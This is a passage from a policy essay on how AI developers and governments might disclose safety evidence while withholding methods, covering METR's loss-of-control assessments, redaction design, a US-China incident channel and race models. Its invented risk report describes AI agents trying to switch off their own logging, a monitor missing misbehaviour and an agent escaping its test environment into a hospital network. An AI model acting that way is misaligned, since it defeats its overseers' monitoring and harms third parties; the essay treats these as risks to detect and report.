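The fourth option would require inspectors to count and visit computing clusters, but not to read anyone's algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* develops a similar idea and would also prohibit some research into better methods, for much the same reason as Barnett. It cites two legal precedents, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets American agencies impose secrecy on patent applications, and the arms-export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996. A ban on the research itself would go further than those laws, which mainly controlled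 who could learn about an invention or receive it.

### How solid the leak estimates are

These leaks are to covert projects, which are secret efforts to build stronger AI in breach of the deal. Kokotajlo's team calls its percentages very rough guesses, and says that it has no security experts and would welcome their forecasts.

The guesses depend on how much progress consists of ideas that people can easily pass on. A paper can describe a new model architecture, but a huge library of training tasks, software tuned to particular chips, and methods that work only on a vast cluster are much harder to transfer. This is why even total transparency would leak only about two-thirds of progress. Under filtered transparency, researchers would still go home knowing the main ideas. Algorithmic security reduces the estimated leak to 14% by keeping researchers on site.

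*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, gives some support to this ranking. Its researchers point out that a spy can pick up some insights from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, whereas weights sit in files that a company can lock away. They identify 44 routes of attack and propose five levels of protection. However, they consider the problem difficult but not intractable, while Kokotajlo's team thinks protecting algorithms from the most capable states would be incredibly hard. If RAND is right, the stricter options might leak less than the table suggests, and openness would compare less favourably.

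The percentages also don't specify a time period. A rival can read a published idea immediately, while a spy may take two years to get it, by which time it may be out of date. Two options that leaked the same share could therefore help a covert project by very different amounts.

A rough calculation shows why Kokotajlo's team accepts 67%. RAND's estimate of the gain from better algorithms, about threefold a year, matches the low end of Barnett's range and compounds to ninefold over two years. If the percentages apply to that growth on a logarithmic scale, a covert project would gain about 4.4-fold under total transparency, 2.8-fold under filtered transparency and 1.4-fold under algorithmic security. In one branch of the scenario, such a project has the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2029, while the world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research. The legal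 projects would have 200 times as much computing as the covert one, so a threefold difference in the gain from leaked algorithms would not close the gap. The plan would also steer companies towards progress that comes from more computing, which would leave fewer new ideas to leak.

This reasoning fails if somebody discovers a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Some critics of the plan think this is likely, and under total transparency every government and criminal group could read the method as soon as the world's regulators did. Developers could also apply new techniques to models whose weights are already public. Governments cannot take back an algorithm once it is published, whereas they can relax secrecy later if it proves too strict.

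Kokotajlo's team accepts the risk because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Under secrecy, a few officials would decide which training methods are safe, and the best-informed people they could ask would work for the companies they regulate. If the research were public, academics and competing companies could check the same evidence. More people could work on safety using the latest models, and a developer would find it harder to train a hidden loyalty into a system that governments and armies might depend on.

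The team uses models that reason in readable text as an example of how openness slows a race. Many researchers value readable reasoning because it lets people monitor what the model is thinking. But each company has a reason to look for a more powerful alternative that humans can't read, in case a competitor finds one first. If every company could see what the others were doing, it would know whether anyone was looking for such an alternative, and whoever found one would have to share it. Some incentive might remain, since the first company to use a method could still gain customers before others caught up.

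Kokotajlo's team concedes to supporters of confidential filing that a lab required to publish every result may avoid experiments likely to make its model look bad.

### Cotra's experience, and the price of openness

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, supports the idea from practical experience. She works at METR and had just helped run a months-long study of the risk that AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta might escape control. The questions METR sent each company had to be obviously relevant to that risk. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read (all four companies said theirs did not), but it could not make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of a company's training process.

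Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the full material. Cotra recalls that many new considerations came up once the group could talk to more people. This is one participant's account, but it is direct evidence that a small circle of experts misses things. It is weaker evidence for publishing the material publicly, because the people who helped were METR's peers, and a larger group of cleared experts might have done as well.

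Cotra doubts that governments will adopt total transparency, because they would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. She thinks this would leave the public less able to tell whether the most powerful AI systems deserve trust.

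The size of the second loss depends on what a lead is for. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of a leader and a follower in AI, separates two measures. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. A leader with a calendar lag of six months might be able to pause for only two, because a follower who can read its methods need not rediscover them. Publication therefore reduces the time that a leader could have used for safety, which was Bostrom's worry. Under Plan A this matters less as long as the deal holds, because the follower has to slow down too. If the deal collapses, the leader has lost its margin, and many more laboratories know how to continue. How quickly rivals copy published work is an empirical question.

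China might not want the deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports public knowledge of how developers train their models, but its author thinks China may see little need for such an invasive agreement. The author puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, isn't sure it will grow, and lists industries, from batteries to robots, in which China is ahead. A reply defending the plan concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but adds that the United States would then have more. A deal would still be difficult because the state with the most to reveal usually has the least reason to agree.

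The same critique points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators approve, American experts are frightened, and the two countries' leaders threaten each other by telephone until Xi Jinping accepts a ban on both countries. Openness let the Americans spot the danger early, but it also created the crisis. Kokotajlo's team thinks case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a government that can see everything its rival is doing will sometimes see something alarming, and it needs to know in advance how the dispute will be handled.

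### Publishing only the safety methods

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay written mainly with secret state projects in mind, calls for much less openness. Developers would keep private whatever makes their models powerful but publish their alignment methods, the techniques for making an AI system behave as its makers intend. They would release the code, training procedures and tests for these methods, along with the results of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave and any failures. Outsiders would have to reproduce the work before a developer could deploy the system.

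Suppose American researchers find a better way to detect deceptive answers. If the government classifies it, American systems become safer for a time, but Chinese systems do not. A Chinese system that escaped control could still harm Americans. If the researchers publish the method, both countries become safer. The essay holds that the United States would lose almost nothing, because the method doesn't help anyone train a larger model.

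The race in *Agreements Have a Clock* shows why a leader might care about its rival's safety. After the leader reaches the final level of capability, the follower keeps going until it gets there too, and only the follower's own safety knowledge makes its systems less dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects other states to adopt a solution to the alignment problem if one state finds and shares it, and adds that sharing such information would signal a wish to cooperate and avoid a race. But a rival in a hurry might ignore a method that slows its models down. *Agreements Have a Clock* also considers the case in which an agreement commits the follower to the leader's safety research.

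The obvious objection is that many methods improve both safety and capability, like the training on human judgements that Bucknall and colleagues discuss. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* accepts this and places methods on a spectrum, with monitoring systems, tests and tools for examining a model's inner workings at the end that adds little capability. For mixed methods, developers could remove the details that would make a rival's models stronger, and where they could not, the state would accept a small loss. Its author thinks it would be worse for every country to work on safety in secret. But this answer weakens two of the essay's other claims, because publication would now have a downside and outsiders may be unable to reproduce a method with details missing. The proposal's value depends on how many useful methods are mostly about safety.

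Even a pure safety method can have military value. An army may hold back a powerful AI system because its officers don't trust the system to follow orders. If a rival state publishes a reliable way to control such systems, the army can deploy its own. The chance of an accident falls, but the publishing state faces a stronger opponent. That state might still prefer a stronger opponent to one with an unreliable weapon.

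The essay's proposal relies on legislatures and other democratic institutions to make security agencies publish, on the assumption that the agencies won't do so voluntarily. Those institutions could not compel a Chinese military project to publish. American publication could still make Chinese systems safer, but Americans would learn nothing about those systems in return.

### Sharing technology to stop a race

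A government could also trade its knowledge instead of giving it away. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model such a trade between two rivals developing risky technology. The laggard promises not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons are entitled to such help.

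When the rewards for winning are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 and the laggard loses 2 by racing. The leader can offer a package of technology that is worth 20 to the laggard, but the leader loses 10 by giving it away.

| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Value of racing to the laggard | Leader's expected loss if the laggard races | Result |
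|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 5 | The leader won't give up 10 to avoid losing 5, so they race |
| 15% | 13 | 15 | The laggard prefers the package and the leader prefers to share it, so they make a deal |
| 40% | 38 | 40 | The laggard prefers to race |

In the last case the leader could offer more technology, but that might bring the laggard still closer to the prize. Stafford and Trager use a richer model, in which the contest unfolds over time and some new technologies harm both sides, so their range can't be converted directly into months of American lead.

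Paying the laggard would work less well than sharing knowledge with it. A leader that promised yearly payments would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared technology gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word, because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks it. Stafford and Trager also show that such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring on both sides.

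In Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, information that helps the other side is an unwanted effect of inspection. Here the leader shares it deliberately, in exchange for restraint. This gives some support to the claim that openness can slow a race, but it supports private exchange better than publication. A leader can stop sharing new discoveries with a laggard that cheats. Once the leader publishes a discovery, the laggard has it even if it breaks its promise, and other states that promised nothing get it too.

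The bargain also requires the leader to find technology that is valuable to the laggard but of little use for building what the laggard has given up. This can be hard. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study a similar problem in an economic model where a technology leader can transfer dual-use technology to a laggard while both divide their resources between arms and ordinary production. The leader has to consider how the transfer will affect arming as well as trade and output. A general-purpose AI method would be especially awkward to trade, because a laggard could use it to improve a hospital's software and then to train the model it had promised not to build.

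## The case for disclosures that show safety but withhold methods

Some people want AI developers to give readers a conclusion about a system's safety and good reasons to trust it, but leave out whatever made the system powerful. A restaurant does something similar when it displays a hygiene certificate without publishing its recipes. Customers trust the certificate because an inspector has been in the kitchen and they know roughly what inspectors look for.

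This is possible because checking a claim usually takes less information than repeating the work behind it. The sensor at the missile plant under the 1987 treaty worked on this principle. To judge whether a model might escape its makers' control, a Chinese official needs to know how it behaved, who was watching it and how the developer responded to failures, but not the data recipe. Full publication would reveal the recipe as well, and a confidential filing would give the official none of this information.

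Some facts both reassure a rival and help it, like the intrusion score in the invented system card. A developer can publish a vaguer version of such a fact, or show the original to a third-party assessor, an independent body that inspects a developer's systems or records and reports its conclusions. Either way, readers get less evidence, so it matters a lot how the developer decides which details to withhold and from whom.

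### Design choices

The simplest option is to report whether a model reached a threshold instead of giving its score. Suppose the company in the invented card had decided before testing that it would restrict any model that completed at least 16 of the 20 network intrusions. It could then report only that the model completed fewer than 16. A rival wouldn't learn that the true score was 14, or that the previous model had completed 5. Anthropic did something similar when it said that Claude had not yet made its research twice as fast.

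The company has to fix the threshold in advance, or it could look at the score and pick a number slightly above it. Even a threshold fixed in advance hides the trend, because a model that scores 5 and one that scores 15 get the same report, and the next model may pass the limit without warning. Reporting scores in bands would help. If the bands were 0–7, 8–15 and 16–20, readers would see a rise from 5 to 15 as a move from the lowest band to the middle one. Neither bands nor thresholds can hide a crossing for long, though, because rivals can guess what happened when a company that has reported "below the limit" for a year stops reporting.

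Combining figures across companies conceals which of them is ahead. Suppose AI agents working alone use an average of 40% of the research computing at four companies. A rival learns how far automation has gone in the industry, but not which laboratory to spy on. But if three of the companies also publish their own figures of 30%, 35% and 45%, anyone can work out that the fourth is at 50%. An average can also hide that one company is pulling far ahead, as could happen with the annual report that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed. Publishing the range as well, here 30% to 50%, would show how far apart the companies are without naming any of them.

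Delayed publication suits some facts better than others. Software companies commonly hold back the details of a security flaw until they have fixed it, and an AI developer can do the same with a gap in its monitoring. To avoid helping a rival catch up, a developer has to withhold a method for longer than the rival's lag. If Chinese developers are eight months behind, a method that an American company publishes after six months could still save them two months. Delay works less well for safety assessments, because a six-month-old assessment is a poor guide to the models a company is using now.

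A developer can also disclose different amounts to different readers, giving the public its conclusions, a regulator the evidence and an assessor direct access. Plan A's filtered option, in which outsiders would get reports that both governments had approved, is one form of this. The short version could mislead, so someone outside the company who has read the full version needs to confirm that the two agree.

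That person can also tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it mattered. SB 53 requires companies to describe what they remove, and Anthropic has promised to disclose that each redaction exists. But readers can't learn from either disclosure whether the missing passage would have changed the conclusion.

### Sorting a risk report

Suppose the company in the invented card must now write a full risk report. The table rates, from a rival government's point of view, eight items the report might include. The ratings are rough judgements, and reasonable people would change some of them.

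| Item | Reassurance | Use to a rival | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the intrusion tests | Some | Some | A band, with the limits fixed before testing |
| The industrial control system that the model breaks into most easily | None | High | Full detail to the regulator and the system's maker; a public note that a passage is missing |
| Training on tasks the model wrote for itself | None | High | Left out of the public report; the assessor asks how it affects safety |
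| Three attempts to switch off logging, all stopped | High | Low | Published in full |
| A kind of misbehaviour that the monitor misses | Some, once repaired | High until repaired | The assessor at once; the public after the repair |
| Share of research computing that AI uses by itself | High if the share is small | Some | An average and a range across companies |
| A stronger unreleased model at the Nevada site | None | Some | No location; a statement that the assessment covers every model in use |
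| An agent that left its test environment and reached a foreign hospital's network | High if the warning is prompt | Low, apart from the flaw it used | Immediate notice to the foreign government; a public account later |

Leaving aside the hospital, which needs separate treatment, the public text might read:

> Our new model is in the middle band for hacking without human help, up from the lowest band for the previous model. In 9,000 monitored sessions, the new model tried to switch off its own logging three times, and our monitor stopped each attempt. Last quarter an outside assessor found a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor missed, and has since confirmed that we fixed it. The assessor's conclusions cover every model we use, including any we have not released. At four leading companies, AI working alone uses 30% to 50% of research computing. We removed one passage about vulnerable equipment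 and one about training. The assessor read both and found that neither changed the conclusions.

A government that fears loss of control is better off with this disclosure than with the original card, because it gets the same facts about logging plus an outsider's opinion of the monitor. A government that fears falling behind learns less about this company but more about the industry. A government that fears an attack gets little reassurance, because a model in the middle band for hacking is still alarming and the text can't show what the American government intends to do with it.

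The sentence about unreleased models works only if the company includes it in every disclosure, even when it has no such model. Otherwise, rival states could infer from the sentence that the company has an unreleased model and target it for espionage.

The hardest decision is whether to withhold the training method, because its relevance to safety becomes clear only when someone connects it with the attempts to switch off logging. If the public report omits the method, the assessor is the only outsider who can make that connection, and needs enough access to do so.

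### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The fullest real attempt at this kind of disclosure is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came from the study that Ajeya Cotra helped run. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments,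 but the companies had no right to veto the text. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. A foreign government can learn something useful about four leading American developers from this conclusion, which includes none of their training methods. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. This makes it harder for a rival to identify the leader, but also harder for the public to identify a careless company.

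METR's *Progress Report* (2026) appeared in May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. It recommends assessing companies at regular intervals rather than individual models at launch. Regular assessments cover models a company hasn't released. They also give rivals fewer clues about launch timing, since a scheduled assessment doesn't signal that a launch is near.

METR based its conclusion partly on what the agents could not yet do, and it expected that limit to weaken substantially within months. Later reports will then have to rely more on safeguards, and attackers would most want the details of those safeguards. Disclosures that show safety but withhold methods may therefore become harder to write as the systems become more worrying.

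The questionnaire's more immediate weakness was that it left METR little room to discover dangers it had not thought of. Cotra explains that METR had to know the structure of its argument in advance so that it could design questions to fill in each part. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to withhold methods, because the assessor must decide what matters before seeing the material. In the invented example, an assessor who had never heard about the self-written tasks would have had no reason to ask about them.

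One remedy is to put the assessor inside the company. A METR researcher spent several weeks working within Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, to test how it monitors its agents. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately, and METR drew on the findings for its report. An assessor on the inside can follow up surprising results right away, while outside readers still see only the conclusions. Cotra is especially keen to do more of this. However, the assessor learns many more secrets, and the company has to trust one more person to keep them.

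METR has since carried out a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, listed in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It now proposes to examine developers' internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities. A good answer on the last point would greatly reassure a government that fears a runaway lead. A rival's planners would also want that answer most, so it is a natural candidate for reporting in bands or combined figures.

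### Redacted reports and levels of assurance

A less demanding arrangement is for the company to write its own risk report and have an outsider check it. METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, and later published a review of part of the February 2026 risk report. Readers get the company's argument at length and a second opinion on it. But the company chooses which argument to make, so the reviewer may spend more time looking for errors in that argument than for risks the company left out.

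Outside reviewers can also publish what they told a company to change. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing the risks of its gpt-oss models, then summarised its recommendations and OpenAI's response. Such a summary shows foreign readers whether the company listens to criticism, which is relevant to safety but almost useless for building a model.

For some questions, a short assurance is enough, and a company can give one without describing its whole training process. When METR tested GPT-5, it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the results could be trusted. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. But METR had to take OpenAI's word for the answers, which is a weaker basis for confidence than inspection.

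An assessor's verdict means little unless readers know how thoroughly the assessor looked. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The lowest is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A customer might accept the lowest level, but a rival government has more reason to suspect deception and would presumably want the highest, which no company could provide quickly.

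Readers also need to know who controlled the published text. For its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked AI companies what arrangements they had made for outside evaluators' findings. In the survey's most open option, evaluators publish what they like once the model is released. In others, the company reviews the text and may redact it, or publishes its own summary instead. In the most closed, the findings stay inside the company. The METR report falls between free publication and company review with redaction, because the companies could remove their own secrets but could not block publication.

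An auditor might spend six months inside a laboratory but have no control over what is published, so the company could reduce the findings to three favorable sentences. A report that gave only the assurance level would make this look like excellent scrutiny. It would be better to state both the assurance level and who controlled publication at the top.

### Who chooses what to leave out

Critics can fairly object that the companies still choose the redactions. Participants in METR's exercise could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledges how much judgement this involved. The companies also redacted some interesting supporting details, which METR did not mention because it considered them too minor to qualify the statement.

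METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It admits that this led it to contest relatively few redactions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

The redaction statement is still worth having, because readers learn from it that an outsider saw the missing material and staked its reputation on the claim that the material doesn't undermine the conclusions. Otherwise they would have to guess whether a gap conceals a trade secret or a serious danger. But the statement can cover only what the companies gave METR, not the answers to questions METR was unable to ask, which may matter more.

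Clearer rules would help, and METR wants future assessments to have them. A contract could list the permitted grounds for redaction in advance, and a regulator could check a sample of the redacted passages against that list. The regulator would see only a few of each company's secrets, so this would increase the risk of theft less than collecting everything would.

The right to leave silently is harder to defend. Any participant could withdraw from the pilot, for any reason, until it approved the release of its non-public information. Suppose six companies join a similar pilot and two leave after reading alarming private reports about themselves. The public report would describe the four remaining, fairly reassuring companies. Readers would not know that two had left, and would be more reassured than the evidence justified.

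METR gave companies the option to leave in order to preserve its relationships with them, and a first attempt without that option might have attracted fewer companies. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it gets weaker with each repetition, as companies learn what the process involves. One compromise would be to publish how many companies began and how many finished, without naming those that left. With so few large developers, people would soon start guessing which ones had left, and this might itself discourage companies from leaving. A law requiring assessment would remove the problem within one country, although a company could still fight over what the assessor was allowed to see.

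Such disclosures also raise a national-security objection, which is that they are one-sided. All four companies in METR's exercise are American. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but without the developers' involvement. Beijing therefore gets a picture of what happens inside American laboratories, while Washington gets nothing comparable in return. The United States may still gain if the picture makes China less likely to panic. But if Congress were asked to make such assessments compulsory, it would probably want China to do something similar, and only governments can arrange that.

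### The US-China channel for AI incidents

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents after a summit in Washington in late September 2026. They also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" throughout. The Trump administration uses this term for AI in general, so the agreement isn't limited to systems that far exceed human abilities.

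Through this channel, one state discloses information to another. This avoids the main weakness of a company's report, that a company can't speak for its government. Each warning goes to only one foreign government, which must give the same kind of warning in return.

Suppose the agent that reached the hospital's network was American and the hospital was in Chengdu. Without a warning, Chinese investigators could easily mistake the intrusion for an attack. They would need to learn from the warning when the intrusion began, which machines the agent had reached, whether it was still running, and that nobody had ordered it to go there. They would not need the model's test scores or its training method. But they would need enough technical detail to clean up the hospital's systems, and that detail could expose a software flaw that American agencies would rather keep secret.

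Very little of this is settled. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what the governments still had to decide in October. They had no shared definition of a major risk or a serious loss of control. They also had to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

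The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states adopted in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, is a partial model. It requires a government to warn other countries when a release of radiation could cross a border and affect their safety, and it lists the facts the warning must include. Governments may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI would cover the agent in the hospital's network but not the three attempts to switch off logging, which harmed nobody abroad. It would probably also exempt military systems, which a rival may fear most.

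The federal government would also have to learn of incidents in time to warn Beijing. If the United States promised a warning within 48 hours, a company could meet California's 15-day deadline, or New York's 72-hour one, and still report too late. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first while the federal government was slow. California could shorten its deadlines, but the federal government would still run the hotline.

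Even warnings and safety talks leak information. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued the talks for the insight they offered into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. A government that knows this will be tempted to report only the incidents the other side would discover anyway. Two of the most important unsettled questions are therefore what happens when a government fails to report an incident and what counts as one, since a vague definition would make failures easy to excuse.

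The dialogue could also cover methods for checking models. In November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Sharing these fits the case for withholding methods quite well, because a general procedure for testing a model gives little help in building one. The exact tasks used in the tests would be more sensitive, for the same reasons that led the White House to classify its own hacking tests.

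The governments had already discussed AI for the first time during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese participants told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. It is unclear whether that session took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

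On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri considers the incident channel a good first step, but points out that it is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

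## Does learning what a rival's AI can do calm a government or alarm it?

Choosing among the three proposals requires some idea of how a government reacts when it learns how strong a rival's AI is. If this information calms governments, developers should publish more of it, but if it makes them race harder or think about attacking, developers have a reason to keep their test scores vague. Game theorists have worked out conditions for both reactions, and there is also a real case to compare with the theory. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and people in China spent the next six months responding.

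### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

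A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle where none of them could do better by changing its own choice. If each of n teams knows only its own capability x, that point is

s = x / (en − e + 1)

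If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team:

s = Δ / e

In both cases s cannot go above 1.

With e = 1 and µ = 2, a team with a capability of 1.5 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster if it wins. If the teams learn each other's capabilities and the rival has 1.4, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1. At a safety level of 0.5, for example, the leader's score would be 1.0, and the rival could beat it with a safety level just under 0.4. The rival prefers an almost 40% chance of winning without disaster to certain defeat, so it would cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own in reply. Once the leader's safety level reaches 0.1, the rival could win only by taking no precautions, which would gain it nothing.

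If the rival has 0.5 instead, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

| Capabilities | Risk of disaster if each team knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

With these numbers, sharing the information makes exactly half of the possible races safer, those in which the weaker team has less than half the leader's capability. Average safety still falls, because safety cannot go above 100%. A team with a huge lead has more than it needs to be fully safe, while a team with a tiny lead gives up almost all its precautions.

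Teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, a position no AI company is in today. In this example, such teams take every precaution because each has an even chance of winning anyway, and cutting corners would hurt them as much as it helped.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing capabilities can reduce the danger when enmity is low and cutting corners counts for a lot compared with skill. For example, with enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (µ) at 1, their formulas give a 56% risk if each of two teams knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's.

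### How luck changes the result

In that model the better score wins every time, even if the margin is a thousandth of a point. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped this assumption and let luck play a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state A beats state B is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_A − k_B)))

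The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model approaches the earlier one.

States have less reason to cut safety when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Suppose two states have equal capabilities, know it, and have the maximum enmity. At m = 1, a state that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 52.5% and accepts a 10% chance of disaster if it wins, so the cut isn't worth making. At m = 20, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 88%, so both states will make it, and then cut again. Under the equations, their safety level settles at 2/m, which means full precautions at m = 2, a third at m = 6 and a tenth at m = 20.

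Learning about a rival's capability can therefore calm a state or alarm it. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but they cut precautions when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger when m and enmity are both high, so telling both states about both capabilities raises the risk. As m falls, the first effect becomes larger and the same information lowers the risk. In their simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the information raises the risk when m is above about 6 and lowers it when m is below that.

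Secrecy does more harm when luck plays a larger part in the race, because a weak state that doesn't know how far behind it is may cut corners and win by luck. Showing it the gap gives it less reason to cut corners. In this model, as in the earlier one, telling a state only about its own capability never helps.

They suggest that m is low when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when a technology predictably improves on an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British could forecast roughly when they would have a weapon, and they began to put speed ahead of caution.

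Their examples from the missile and space races are suggestive but fit the theory loosely. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles to its own 40. The truth would presumably have calmed Washington, but the Americans were reacting partly to a false disclosure, so this is hardly a case of silence causing a race. Sputnik, launched in October 1957, fits better. It showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they sped up a satellite programme that President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent.

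### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing what it is doing

In both models each side chooses its precautions once, but companies can change course every month, so they can also use information to respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while the level of capability that is safe rises at a fixed rate. If either firm goes above that level, both are exposed to disaster. The firms can race or pace themselves, and pacing becomes harder to sustain if each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release, because a firm that speeds up in secret gets a head start before the other can respond.

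Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), makes a related point about stopping altogether. Its main argument holds only if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and is sure that the other is rational.

Disclosing a rival's capabilities can have a different effect from disclosing its conduct. News that the other side is only slightly behind can make a one-off race more dangerous, whereas news that it has slowed down can help keep a long race under control. A system card mostly covers capabilities. The regular reports on internal systems that METR and Americans for Responsible Innovation want would include more about conduct.

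None of these models includes the possibility that one side attacks the other. That possibility is central to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Karl Mueller emphasises what leaders believe, because a government that thought its rival was about to build an AI that could disarm a nuclear power might strike first, even if no such AI were possible.

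These views can be reconciled. Accurate information should calm a government that has overestimated its rival's AI and alarm one that has underestimated it. A disclosure's effect therefore depends on what the government already believed, which outsiders rarely know.

### What Anthropic announced

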